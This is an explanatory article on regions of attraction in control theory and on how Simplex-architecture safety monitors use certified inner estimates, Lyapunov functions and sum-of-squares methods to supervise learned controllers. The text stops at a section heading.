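# Conservative estimates of the region of attraction in safety monitors for learned controllers

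## What a region of attraction is

A controller is a program or circuit that measures what a machine is doing and determines what its motors, valves or control surfaces do next. Engineers now often train a neural network as the controller, using a simulated pendulum, robot or aircraft, until it does the job well, often better than a controller designed by hand. But usually nobody can prove that it will always do so. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) calls this lack of formal stability guarantees a fundamental limitation of most learning-based controllers.

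A common remedy is to keep a second controller in reserve, one simple enough to analyse. A monitor, a small program that checks the system many times a second, switches to this fallback controller when the learned controller is driving the system toward a dangerous state. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built this arrangement for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that the controller must balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. Once the rod has tipped too far or too fast, though, the fallback cannot bring it back either. The monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible, so it must identify the states from which the fallback succeeds. Control engineers call the set of those states the fallback's region of attraction.

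### States, inputs and the closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. The Furuta pendulum has four: the angles of the arm and the rod, and the rate at which each is changing. The angles alone are not enough, because a rod that leans two degrees and is rising is much easier to balance than one that leans two degrees and is falling.

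The control input, written u, is the quantity the controller sets, such as a motor voltage. Real actuators have limits, so u must stay within a bounded range. A digital controller picks a value of u and holds it for a short time, called the control period, before measuring again and picking another. For the pendulum of Nesti and colleagues, the control period is 4 milliseconds.

A model of the machine alone has the form dx/dt = f(x, u), meaning that the rate at which the state x changes depends on the state and on the input u. When a controller computes the input from the state, as u = k(x), the state determines the input and the input changes the state. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, call this cycle a closed loop. Its behaviour follows from dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), in which the rate of change depends only on x.

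An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stands still. It is asymptotically stable, in the definition on Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, the online companion to that textbook, if states that start near it stay near it and converge to it as time passes. That is a local property: some neighbourhood of the equilibrium is good, but it could be very small. The region of attraction is what tells an engineer how far the good behaviour extends. With the equilibrium at zero, the definition is

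R = { x₀ : if x(0) = x₀, then x(t) → 0 as t → ∞ }.

A starting state belongs to the region of attraction if the closed loop's trajectory from it (the path of states the system passes through) tends to the equilibrium as time goes to infinity.

### Why recovery can fail

The region of attraction of a stable linear system is the whole state space. A closed loop is linear if dx/dt = Ax for some fixed matrix A, and in such a system, scaling the starting state scales every later state by the same factor. Every trajectory is therefore a scaled copy of one that starts in a small ball around zero, so if the trajectories from that ball converge to zero, so do all the others.

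Nonlinear systems do not scale in this way. In the system dx/dt = −x + x³, the cubic term is negligible near zero and the state decays. At x = 1 the two terms cancel, and at x = 2 the state grows at a rate of 6. The equilibrium at zero is stable, but its region of attraction is only the interval −1 < x < 1.

Limited actuators have the same effect even if the machine itself is linear, as Stein (2003) explains. An unstable machine has some direction in its state space along which a deviation grows by itself, and larger deviations grow faster. Because the actuator can only push so hard, a large enough deviation keeps growing whatever the controller commands. Closed-loop systems with unstable components are therefore "only locally stable", in Stein's phrase, and designers have to verify that the worst disturbances do not push the system out of its region of attraction.

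Stein's example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable for a pilot to fly for long without automatic help. He simulated a prototype controller for it with a limit on how fast the control surfaces could move. Small commands produced normal, though rather lively, responses. Larger commands reached the rate limit, and a very small further increase then made the aircraft diverge. The responses show little sign that this boundary is near, which is a good reason to calculate where it lies.

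### A worked example with one state

The smallest system with this kind of edge has a single number as its state:

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

With u = 0, any deviation from zero doubles about every 0.69 time units. The fallback is u = −2x, clipped to [−1, 1]. The system is symmetric about zero, so we only need to consider positive x.

- From 0 to 0.5 the clipping has no effect. The closed loop is dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, and the state decays to zero.
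- Between 0.5 and 1 the fallback is pushing as hard as it can, u = −1, which leaves dx/dt = x − 1. This is negative, so x falls, slowly at first. The gap 1 − x grows in proportion to eᵗ. Starting from 0.9 the gap is 0.1, and it reaches 0.5 after ln 5 ≈ 1.61 time units, at which point the unclipped behaviour takes over. From 0.99 the same journey takes about 3.91.
- At exactly 1, dx/dt = 0. The state stays put, at a second equilibrium, and never gets to zero.
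- Above 1, dx/dt = x − 1 is positive with the fallback still at full effort. From 1.1 the state reaches 2 after about 2.30 time units and keeps going.

The region of attraction is therefore exactly the set of states with |x| < 1. A better fallback would not enlarge it, because when x ≥ 1, even u = −1 cannot make dx/dt negative.

A worse controller can shrink the region of attraction. In *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues study a version of this system with a second state that decays if left alone. They distinguish the null controllable region, which contains every state that some input signal can bring to zero, from the region of attraction, which depends on the controller. In their simulations the first state obeys the same equation as above, and the null controllable region is again |x₁| < 1. The controller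 u = −3x₁, clipped, recovers from all of it. A more conventional design that also reacts to the second state, u = −6x₁ − 3x₂, clipped, does not. From x₁ = −0.8, x₂ = 2.8, it computes −3.6 and clips that to −1, so x₁ falls at a rate of 1.8 when it needs to rise, and the state escapes to infinity. The simpler controller computes 2.4 from the same state and clips it to 1, so x₁ starts rising at a rate of 0.2.

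### Sets that resemble it

Several other sets appear in work on safety monitors, and it is easy to take one of them for the region of attraction.

An invariant set is one that trajectories never leave once they enter it. Under the fallback in the worked example, the set |x| ≤ 0.8 and the whole region of attraction are both invariant, but so is the set of all x ≥ 1, from which no trajectory returns. Invariance alone therefore does not guarantee recovery. A set can also guarantee recovery without being invariant. One example is the set made up of |x| ≤ 0.2 and the separate interval from 0.6 to 0.8. A trajectory starting at 0.7 leaves this set at 0.6, crosses the gap and still ends at zero. Serry and Liu (2024), in *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, make the general point that any subset of a safe region of attraction guarantees recovery, whether or not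 the subset is invariant.

A system can also break a safety limit while converging to its equilibrium. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) work with a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Suppose the robot is 0.9 metres off the path, moving at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second and pointed 30 degrees outwards. It is drifting away from the path at 0.75 metres per second, and at that rate it will reach the limit in about 0.13 seconds. A fallback that turns the robot too slowly may well bring it back to the path eventually, but only after it has broken the limit. The starting state is then in the region of attraction but is not recoverable, because a recoverable state is one from which the fallback reaches the equilibrium and keeps every safety limit on the way.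 Jäger and colleagues call the set of recoverable states the safe region of attraction. They require the recovery to work for every value of the uncertain parameters, which for their robot means every path curvature in the range considered.

Usage varies. *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region* (Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi, 2004) defines a state as recoverable if some control can bring it to zero within the constraints. This definition is too broad for a monitor that relies on one particular fallback controller, which may not be able to recover all of those states.

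Being within the limits at the current moment is an even weaker condition. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. If the strongest available braking is one unit of deceleration, a car at distance d from the wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). At any higher speed it will hit the wall, even though it has not yet broken any limit.

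The forward reachable set contains the states that the system can reach from a given start in a given time. In the worked example, if x starts at 0.9 and u is held at any allowed value for 0.1 time units, x ends up between 0.889 and 1.100, so part of this set lies inside the region of attraction and part outside. The backward reachable set contains the states from which the closed loop enters a given target set. Under the fallback, the states that enter |x| ≤ 0.5 within time T are those with |x| ≤ 1 − 0.5e⁻ᵀ, which gives bounds of 0.816, 0.932 and 0.975 for T = 1, 2 and 3. These sets approach the full region of attraction as T grows, but do not cover it at any finite T. For a general class of discrete-time systems, Serry and Liu prove the corresponding result that the states that lead into any safe region of attraction around the equilibrium, within the limits, together make up the complete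 set of recoverable states.

### Inner and outer estimates

The worked example is unusual because its region of attraction can be written down. For nonlinear systems, engineers generally have to estimate the region numerically, and whether the estimate is too large or too small matters more than how far off it is.

An inner estimate lies wholly inside the true region. Suppose the monitor in the worked example treats |x| ≤ 0.8 as recoverable. At x = 0.9 it switches to the fallback, although the fallback could still have recovered the system a little later, so some performance is lost. An outer estimate contains the true region and more. If the monitor uses |x| ≤ 1.2, then at x = 1.1 it leaves the learned controller in charge of a system that no input can recover. Jäger and colleagues likewise describe over-approximation as unsafe, while under-approximation makes the monitor switch prematurely.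 An estimate of roughly the right size that extends beyond the true region in some directions and falls short in others is still unsafe wherever it extends beyond.

Inner estimates are the safe choice when a monitor must decide whether it may treat a state as recoverable, because the safe error is to include too few states. When estimating which states might lead to a collision, the safe error is to include too many. *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems*, a 2013 paper on computing inner and outer approximations, accordingly names collision avoidance as a natural use for outer ones. *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems* (2012) describes how to get an inner approximation from an outer one, by constructing an outer approximation of the states that fail and keeping what remains. In the worked example,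 the failing states are those with |x| ≥ 1. If we overestimate them as |x| ≥ 0.8, the remainder, |x| < 0.8, is an inner estimate of the region.

An inner estimate guarantees that the system will recover if the state is in the set when the fallback takes over, provided that the model is correct. The guarantee does not cover where the learned controller might take the system before the monitor's next check.

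### Whose region it is

A region of attraction belongs to a closed loop, so it depends on which controller is acting. A system with a monitor has two controllers and hence two regions. In most monitors the relevant one is the fallback's. Nesti and colleagues estimate the region for their safe controller because they want to know which states it can bring back to equilibrium, and their calculation does not use the neural network's behavior. In the worked example, if the learned controller wrongly applies u = +1 at x = 0.7, the state starts to climb away from equilibrium at a rate of 1.7. It stays below 1 for about 0.16 time units, and during that time the fallback can still bring it back.

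Hobbs and colleagues also describe exceptions, which have no fixed fallback and instead search at each step for the smallest safe correction to the proposed action. These filters rely on a control invariant set, meaning a set that some admissible control can always keep the system inside.

Because the region is tied to the fallback, engineers can retrain or replace the neural network without redoing the safety analysis. They do have to redo it if the machine or its actuators change. If wear reduces the range of u in the worked example from ±1 to ±0.7, the region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 0.7, and |x| ≤ 0.8 changes from an inner estimate to an outer one.

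## How a monitor uses the region to supervise a learned controller

An inner estimate identifies states from which the fallback can recover. The monitor also needs a rule for using the estimate, because it checks the system only once per control period and the learned controller can move the state a long way between checks. Engineers call the combination of learned controller, fallback and monitor the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

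Sha, Seto and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s, well before neural networks became common as controllers. According to *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), it was originally meant to let engineers upgrade a control system safely while it was running. The new software ran the plant, and a simpler, trusted controller stood by in case the new software had a fault.

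Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a method used by Seto and colleagues in *Model Predictive Real-Time Monitoring of Linear Systems*. Seto and colleagues started with a linear model of the plant with limited actuators. They solved a set of linear matrix inequalities, a kind of constraint that computers handle efficiently, to obtain a fallback controller and an ellipsoid inside its region of attraction. The complex controller stayed in charge while the state was well within the ellipsoid, and the fallback took over when the state was about to leave. The method is fast, but Yang, Islam and colleagues point out in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that it applies only to linear plants with linear fallbacks.

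### One decision cycle

Most later monitors also look at the action that the learned controller proposes. In the worked example, dx/dt = x + u, let the control period be 0.1 and let the monitor use the inner estimate |x| ≤ 0.8. If the actuator holds u constant for one period, the state at the end is

x′ = 1.105x + 0.105u.

One cycle then goes as follows.

1. The monitor reads the state, say x = 0.75.
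2. The learned controller proposes an action, say u = +1. The action does not reach the actuator yet.
3. The monitor predicts the state one period later, which is 0.934.
4. It tests whether the predicted state lies in the inner estimate. Here it does not, because 0.934 is greater than 0.8.
5. The monitor therefore discards the action and switches to the fallback. The fallback computes −1.5, clips it to −1, and x falls to 0.724.

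If the learned controller had proposed u = −0.5, the predicted state would have been 0.776, and the monitor would have allowed the action.

A real monitor cannot rely on a single predicted value, because the sensors and the model are inexact. Yang and colleagues therefore compute two sets, one of all the states the plant could pass through during the period and one of all the states it could be in at the end. Their monitor accepts the action only if the first set contains no unsafe states and the second lies entirely in the recoverable region.

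In the worked example, it is enough to test the state at the end of each period. With u constant, x moves in only one direction, so its whole path lies between two points of the estimate. But with several state variables, a trajectory can break a limit and come back within one period. The region-based algorithm of Hobbs and colleagues also tests only the end state, but it uses a discrete-time model, which has no states between steps.

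### Why the cycle is safe

The proof is an induction over the checks. Let S be the certified inner estimate, and assume for now that S is invariant under the fallback, with no state in S breaking a limit. The claim is that the state is in S at every check and that the system breaks no limit between checks. It needs three premises:

- The system starts in S.
- The monitor applies a proposed action only if the path over the next period breaks no limit and ends in S.
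- Otherwise the fallback takes over from the present state, which is already in S.

The state is in S at the first check by the starting premise. Now suppose it is in S at any given check. If the monitor accepts the proposed action, the state will be in S one period later, because the monitor has just tested for this. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback starts from a state in S and keeps the system there. In both cases the state is in S at the next check, so by induction it is in S at every check.

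This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the proof holds even if the controller is badly trained or adversarial. If S guarantees recovery but is not invariant, the argument also requires the fallback to stay in control until the state returns to S.

The proof relies on some less obvious conditions. Yang and colleagues assume that the hardware is reliable and that the learned controller updates its action only when the monitor checks it, so the action cannot change partway through a period. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* adds that the monitor and the fallback must both execute correctly in every control cycle, since the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. That 2017 paper addresses what to do when this condition fails. The model must also cover the plant's actual behavior.

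A monitor with several fallbacks must also record which one the last successful test relied on. In Jäger and colleagues' design, an action passes if at least one fallback can recover from the predicted state, and the monitor stores that fallback's number. When a later action fails for all of them, the stored fallback takes over, because the present state is known to lie in its region.

### What goes wrong if only the present state is tested

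*Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) describes the classic form of Simplex, which uses no prediction and switches to the fallback the moment the state reaches the border of the fallback's stability region. This works if the monitor detects the state at the border, but a monitor that runs once per period may measure the state just inside the border at one check and well outside it at the next.

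In the worked example, a state-only check passes at x = 0.8 because 0.8 is in the estimate, and the learned controller applies u = +1. One period later, x is 0.989. The monitor now switches, but the fallback starts from a state outside S, so the third premise of the induction is false. The fallback still recovers because the true region extends to 1, but the estimate alone gives no reason to expect this. With a control period of 0.2, the same action from 0.8 takes x to 1.199, from which no input can bring it back.

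The present state being in S does not by itself guarantee that the fallback can handle the next state. A monitor that does not predict the next state needs another basis for that guarantee, such as a proven bound on how far the state can move in one period.

### Handing control back

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can switch to the fallback and switch back once the system is "safe and stable". The paper does not specify how far inside the region the system must be to meet that condition, though the choice affects how the system behaves.

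The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the learned controller's proposals pass the test again, which Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched implementation. The induction still holds under this rule, but the two controllers may alternate rapidly. If the control period in the worked example is shortened to 0.01 and the learned controller always proposes u = +1, the monitor accepts the proposal only when x is at most about 0.782. One accepted action takes x to about 0.8, and the fallback then needs about nine periods to bring it back below 0.782, so the actuator jumps from −1 to +1 and back roughly every 0.1 time units. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such chatter can wear out actuators and interrupt other components, and that passengers will find it unpleasant if the fallback's only response is to brake as hard as possible.

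The usual remedy is hysteresis, in which the set for returning control is smaller than the set for taking it over. Jäger and colleagues describe the return set with a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like function that decreases as the fallback drives the system toward equilibrium. Their monitor hands control back only when V(x) ≤ αc, where c defines an ellipsoid well inside the recoverable set and α is between 0 and 1. In the worked example, V = x² and c = 0.64 give |x| ≤ 0.8, and α = 0.25 puts the return at |x| ≤ 0.4. The learned controller then runs for about 25 periods before the fallback takes over, and the fallback needs about 113 periods to bring x down to 0.4. A full cycle lasts about 1.4 time units instead of 0.1.

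In some designs, the smaller return set also matters for safety. In the algorithm Jäger and colleagues published, the first action after the return goes to the motors without a predictive check. That step is safe only if the return set is far enough inside the recoverable set, and they call the hysteresis a formal safety margin for their robot.

Other monitors hold the fallback in place for a fixed time, or until a human operator has looked at the problem.

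### Simulating the fallback

So far the monitor has had a formula for S, such as |x| ≤ 0.8 or an ellipsoid. Hobbs and colleagues call this an explicit safe set. Checking whether a state is in the set takes little computation, but for complex systems with many state variables it may be impossible to compute a set large enough to be useful.

The alternative is to certify only a small set around the equilibrium and check by simulation that the fallback reaches it. After predicting the next state, the monitor simulates the fallback from there for a fixed time. It accepts the proposed action if the simulated recovery stays within all limits and ends in the small set. The recoverable set is defined implicitly as all the states from which this simulation succeeds, so nobody has to write down its boundary. The same induction works with this set in place of S.

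In the earlier example, with x = 0.75, u = +1 and a control period of 0.1, the explicit monitor rejected the action because the predicted state, 0.934, was outside |x| ≤ 0.8. If the small certified set is |x| ≤ 0.5, the fallback needs 2.03 time units to reach it from 0.934. A monitor that simulates 2 time units ahead narrowly rejects the action, while one that simulates 3 accepts it. A longer simulation can therefore compensate for a smaller certified set, and vice versa.

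Longer simulations are also more sensitive to error. Over those 2.03 time units, the fallback pushes at full strength and an error in the starting state grows by a factor of 7.6. Hobbs and colleagues also mention a smaller gap, which is that a simulation computes the state only at separate points in time and so does not prove that the system stays within its limits between them. They consider this good enough for most practical purposes, and a finer time step or a slightly tighter limit reduces the problem.

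Nobody has to prove in advance that the fallback will always find a recovery path, because if it fails to find a new one, the system can follow the most recent path that passed the test. Even a neural network can therefore propose recovery paths, provided that the monitor checks each one.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter is an implicit monitor of this kind, but it supervises a human pilot instead of a learned controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g and the aircraft went into a dive. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

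All this computation must finish within the control period. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* presents an algorithm that computes reachable sets online with a guaranteed upper bound on its running time. On an Infineon microprocessor, the smallest such bound is 32.861 milliseconds, which is too long for a controller that must act every few milliseconds. Jäger and colleagues do nearly all of the computation beforehand, and their monitor takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, though on a much more powerful processor. Yang and colleagues suggest storing precomputed reachable sets in a table, one for each small part of the state space. The lookup is fast, but each entry must cover the worst case anywhere in its part, so the monitor rejects more actions than it needs to.

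Chen and Sankaranarayanan's monitor tests whether some sequence of allowed inputs would keep a linear system safe over the next few steps, whatever the disturbances. It does not include a fallback controller. An alarm therefore means that no allowed sequence is guaranteed to keep the system safe over those steps. If there is no alarm, a suitable sequence exists, but a particular fallback may not produce it.

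### The cost of a small estimate

How much a small estimate reduces performance depends on where the system needs to operate. Suppose that in the worked example it needs to operate near x = 0.9. A learned controller can hold the state there with u = −0.9, and the fallback could recover from it at any time. A monitor with the estimate |x| ≤ 0.95 would accept this action, but one with |x| ≤ 0.8 would never let the system reach that state.

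The loss can be large. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) combined an offline analysis with a reachability computation at run time and proved that the combination keeps the system safe. On an inverted pendulum with a limited actuator, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach, so the earlier monitor had confined the complex controller to less than a third of the region it could safely have used.

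Much of the conservatism comes from the calculation. Programs that compute reachable sets enclose the true set in simpler shapes, and Yang and colleagues explain that the overestimate tends to grow with the length of time covered. The program then fails to prove recovery from many recoverable states, and each of these states can cause an unnecessary switch.

Too many interventions can reduce safety if people respond by turning the monitor off. The developers of the F-16 system therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system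 off.

### Enlarging the set during operation

Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small certified region and extend it when the learned controller proposes an action that would leave it. In their introductory example, the controller can raise or lower a single variable x, which must stay between −3 and 8. The initial analysis certifies only the interval from −1 to 2. At x = 2, the learned controller proposes raising x to 4. The monitor runs a reachability analysis from 4, which shows that the fallback returns the system to the certified interval, and extends the region to the interval from −1 to 4.

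The program next tries to extend the region to 6, but from there the original fallback would let x keep rising until it broke the limit. So it searches for a patch, a short sequence of actions that leads back to the certified region, and finds that "down, down" works. It adds this patch to the fallback and extends the region to 6, then uses another patch to extend it to 8. The induction still holds after each extension because the program adds only states from which the fallback, with any patches, provably stays within the limits and the enlarged region.

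Maderbacher and colleagues also simulated a racing car on two Formula 1 circuits. Most of the extensions came in the first lap, and the number then settled at around 40 per lap. On a desktop computer, an extension took less than a second, compared with about 10 milliseconds for an ordinary check. A second is far too long for many control loops. If the proof is not ready in time, the fallback has to act, and the monitor can use the result later. Repair is even slower, with ten simulated laps taking 4 hours on one circuit and 18 on the other, and they recommend doing it in a simulator before deployment.

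A larger region removes only the unnecessary interventions. In another experiment, a controller kept pumping water into two connected tanks so they would stay as full as possible. The region soon stopped growing, but the fallback still had to step in constantly to prevent an overflow.

Jäger and colleagues (2026) avoid running proofs during operation by computing recoverable sets for their path-following robot in advance, one for each range of path curvature. At run time, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot could meet during a recovery and intersects the corresponding sets. A single set valid for all curvatures would be the intersection of all the sets, so it could be no larger than the monitor's intersection. The gain depends on the curvature estimate being right throughout the recovery.

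Safety limits sometimes change while the system is running. A certified ellipsoid may then overlap with forbidden states, and redesigning the fallback takes too long. Shen and Wang keep the fallback's feedback law but move its reference state, the state it steers toward. The ellipsoid that bounds the recovery is centred on the reference state and passes through the present state, so a reference state closer to the present state gives a smaller ellipsoid. Their program searches for the closest permitted reference state whose ellipsoid stays within the new limits.

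In the simulations, this was between 100 and 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller. With a deadline of 1.5 seconds, it succeeded in 49.44% of cases, while redesign never succeeded. In about half of the cases, however, the program found no reference state for which it could guarantee recovery within the new limits.

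## Computing an estimate that lies inside the region

A monitor starts from a certified inner estimate, such as |x| ≤ 0.8 in the worked example. Simulation alone cannot certify an estimate, because each run follows the fallback from a single starting state and even a small set contains infinitely many. Certification needs an argument that covers the whole set at once, and the standard one goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov in the 1890s.

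### The Lyapunov theorem

There is no simple formula for the motion of a damped pendulum. But friction keeps taking energy out of it, so it must end up at rest, hanging straight down, where its energy is lowest. A Lyapunov function V generalises this energy. We don't have to compute a trajectory to find out how V changes along it, because the chain rule gives the rate from the present state alone:

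dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x).

Here f is the closed loop under the fallback, and ∇V is the vector of partial derivatives of V.

Seiler, Balas and Packard, in *Assessment of aircraft flight controllers using nonlinear robustness analysis techniques*, use the theorem in the following form. Suppose that for some function V and some number γ > 0:

- V is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state.
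- The sublevel set Ω = {x : V(x) ≤ γ} is bounded.
- dV/dt is negative at every state in Ω except the equilibrium.

Then every trajectory that starts in Ω stays in Ω and converges to the equilibrium, so Ω is an inner estimate.

A trajectory that starts in Ω cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above γ and V falls everywhere in Ω. Since V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, it approaches a limit. If that limit were positive, the trajectory would stay at least some fixed distance from the equilibrium. V falls at some minimum rate in that part of Ω, so it would eventually drop below the limit, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and since V is zero only at the equilibrium, the trajectory converges to it.

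The theorem also shows that Ω is invariant, which the monitor's induction requires. The engineer also chooses γ small enough that every state in Ω satisfies the safety limits.

### Why the conditions are needed

Without the first condition, V could keep decreasing while the state diverges. For example, V = −x² decreases along every trajectory of dx/dt = x except the one that stays at zero.

The set must also be bounded, as the worked example with its clipped fallback shows. Let V = x²/(1 + x⁴), which is positive away from zero, rises until |x| = 1 and then falls. The set V ≤ 0.4 has two parts, |x| ≤ 0.707 and |x| ≥ 1.414. V falls along trajectories in both parts, but in the outer part it falls because |x| is growing. From x = 2, the state goes to infinity while V goes to zero.

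V must also strictly decrease. With V = x², dV/dt is zero at x = ±1, where the fallback can only hold the state in place, so the set |x| ≤ 1 contains two states that never recover. A weaker condition is sometimes enough, as Tedrake (2024) explains in *Underactuated Robotics* using a damped pendulum. The pendulum's energy stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, when its speed is zero. But it can stay at zero speed only at an equilibrium, so it still comes to rest.

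Finally, V must fall throughout the sublevel set, and it's easy to misread what a check of this has proved. The lecture slides *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction* give an example with two states:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂.

The slides show that a suitable V is positive and falling at every state with |x₁| < √3, except the equilibrium. Some of those states still don't recover, because a trajectory can leave this strip while V is falling, and V wasn't checked outside it. For example, from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, the state crosses x₁ = √3 in less than 0.2 time units. Beyond that line x₂ stays positive, so x₁ keeps growing.

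The remedy is to use only a sublevel set that fits inside the checked domain. In this example, the smallest value of V on the lines x₁ = ±√3 is 2.25, so the part of V < 2.25 around the origin is a valid estimate. The state that escaped is outside this estimate because V is about 31 there. Peet's lecture notes from Arizona State University include the restriction in the theorem. If the conditions hold on a set X, they certify the sublevel sets that lie in X.

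### An ellipsoid from the linearised system

The theorem does not say how to find V. The quickest way is to start from the linearised system dx/dt = Ax, where A is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the equilibrium. If this system is stable, the equation

AᵀP + PA = −I

has a positive definite solution P, which standard software finds immediately. The function V = xᵀPx then falls everywhere in the linear system, and its sublevel sets are ellipsoids. In the real system the nonlinear terms are negligible close to the equilibrium, so V still falls on a small enough ellipsoid. What remains is to find out how large γ can be.

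The answer depends on how carefully one does this. The slides work through the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a common test case because its region of attraction has a curved, lopsided shape:

dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂.

The linearised system gives V = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂². A crude bound on the nonlinear terms shows that V decreases along trajectories inside a disc, and the largest ellipse V ≤ γ that fits in the disc has γ = 0.618. A tighter bound raises this to 0.803. Fitting the ellipse directly inside the set where V decreases, without the disc, allows γ = 2.25. The ellipse's area is proportional to γ, so the last estimate is about 3.6 times as large as the first, with the same V.

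If V is poorly chosen, even the best γ gives a poor estimate. The linearisation determines the shape of the ellipsoid but contains no information about the dynamics far from the equilibrium. Seiler and colleagues found that the resulting bound is usually orders of magnitude below the one at which failures first appear in simulation.

### Adding the actuator limit

Linearisation also ignores the limits of the actuators. A simple way to deal with this is to consider only states at which a linear fallback stays within its limits. These states form a slab, |bᵀx| < r, and the largest sublevel set of xᵀPx that fits inside it has

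γ = r² / (bᵀP⁻¹b).

With several actuators there are several slabs, and the smallest γ applies.

In the worked example, the fallback is u = −2x, clipped to [−1, 1]. Without the clipping, the closed loop is dx/dt = −x, and V = x² decreases everywhere. The fallback stays within its limits when |2x| ≤ 1, so b = 2, r = 1 and γ = 1/4. The certified estimate is |x| ≤ 0.5, half of the true region.

We can recover the other half without changing V. For x between 0.5 and 1 the clipped fallback gives dx/dt = x − 1, and so

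dV/dt = 2x(x − 1),

which is negative. The same holds on the other side by symmetry. Every γ below 1 therefore satisfies the theorem, and the sets |x| ≤ √γ together cover all of |x| < 1. The first estimate was too small only because the analysis stopped where the clipping began.

With more states, the sublevel set may touch the edge of the slab at one point and leave most of the slab unused. In another example from the slides, the dynamics are known only in the slab |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, and the largest sublevel set that fits is V ≤ 1. Trajectories cannot leave the slab through its edges where V ≤ 10, so the states with V ≤ 10 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 also form an inner estimate, with about four times the area.

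### Sum-of-squares optimisation

In a system with many states, nobody can check by hand that V decreases throughout a set. Sum-of-squares optimisation lets a computer prove it if f and V are polynomials. Then dV/dt is also a polynomial, and the computer has to prove that −dV/dt is positive wherever V ≤ γ.

It is hard in general to decide whether a polynomial is ever negative, but writing it as a sum of squares is sufficient to show that it isn't. For example, x² − 4xy + 7y² equals (x − 2y)² + 3y². To search for such a form, the software writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists all products of the variables up to half the polynomial's degree, and looks for a positive semidefinite matrix Q. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem for which good solvers exist.

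We need −dV/dt to be positive only inside the sublevel set, so the program also searches for a multiplier s(x), itself a sum of squares, such that

−dV/dt − s(x)(γ − V(x)) is a sum of squares.

Inside the set, γ − V is at least zero, so the subtracted term is also at least zero, and −dV/dt must be at least as large as that term. Outside the set, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so −dV/dt can be negative there. In practice, the program also requires a tiny margin so that V strictly decreases.

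The system dx/dt = −x + x³, whose region of attraction is |x| < 1, can be worked out by hand. For V = x², −dV/dt is 2x² − 2x⁴. With the multiplier s = 2x², the expression −dV/dt − s(γ − V) reduces to 2(1 − γ)x², which is a square for every γ below 1, so this one multiplier certifies the entire region.

### The V-s iteration

For a fixed V, the program can find the largest γ by trying different values and solving a convex problem for each. Searching for V as well would be better, but V and s multiply each other, so the combined problem is not convex and solvers can no longer guarantee the best answer. The V-s iteration avoids the product by holding one of the two fixed at a time.

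The engineer first chooses a shape function p(x) = xᵀNx, whose ellipsoids p ≤ β serve to measure progress. The iteration starts from the V of the linearised system and repeats three steps:

1. **γ step.** Hold V fixed. Find the largest γ for which a multiplier proves that V falls on the set V ≤ γ.
2. **β step.** Hold V and γ fixed. Find the largest β for which a second multiplier proves that the ellipsoid p ≤ β fits inside V ≤ γ.
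3. **V step.** Hold γ, β and both multipliers fixed. Find a V that satisfies all the constraints.

The iteration stops when β no longer grows. The third step doesn't maximise anything, and the old V would be a valid answer, but Seiler and colleagues explain that the solver usually returns a different one because its method tends to find solutions well away from the constraints. The new V then leaves room to raise γ and β in the next round. They call this explanation informal and say that a proper theory is still missing.

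The choice of p affects how far the estimate extends in each direction. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2010), in *Nonlinear Region of Attraction Analysis for Flight Control Verification and Validation*, tried two choices of p on a model of a small airliner. One gave an ellipse that extended much further in pitch rate than the other and only slightly less far in angle of attack. They leave the engineer to decide which direction matters more.

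V can also have a degree higher than two, so the estimate need not be an ellipsoid, or even convex. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025) applies an iterative procedure of this kind to the reversed Van der Pol oscillator. The procedure starts with an elliptical shape and ends with an estimate whose boundary lies almost exactly on the true one.

### How far sum-of-squares methods scale

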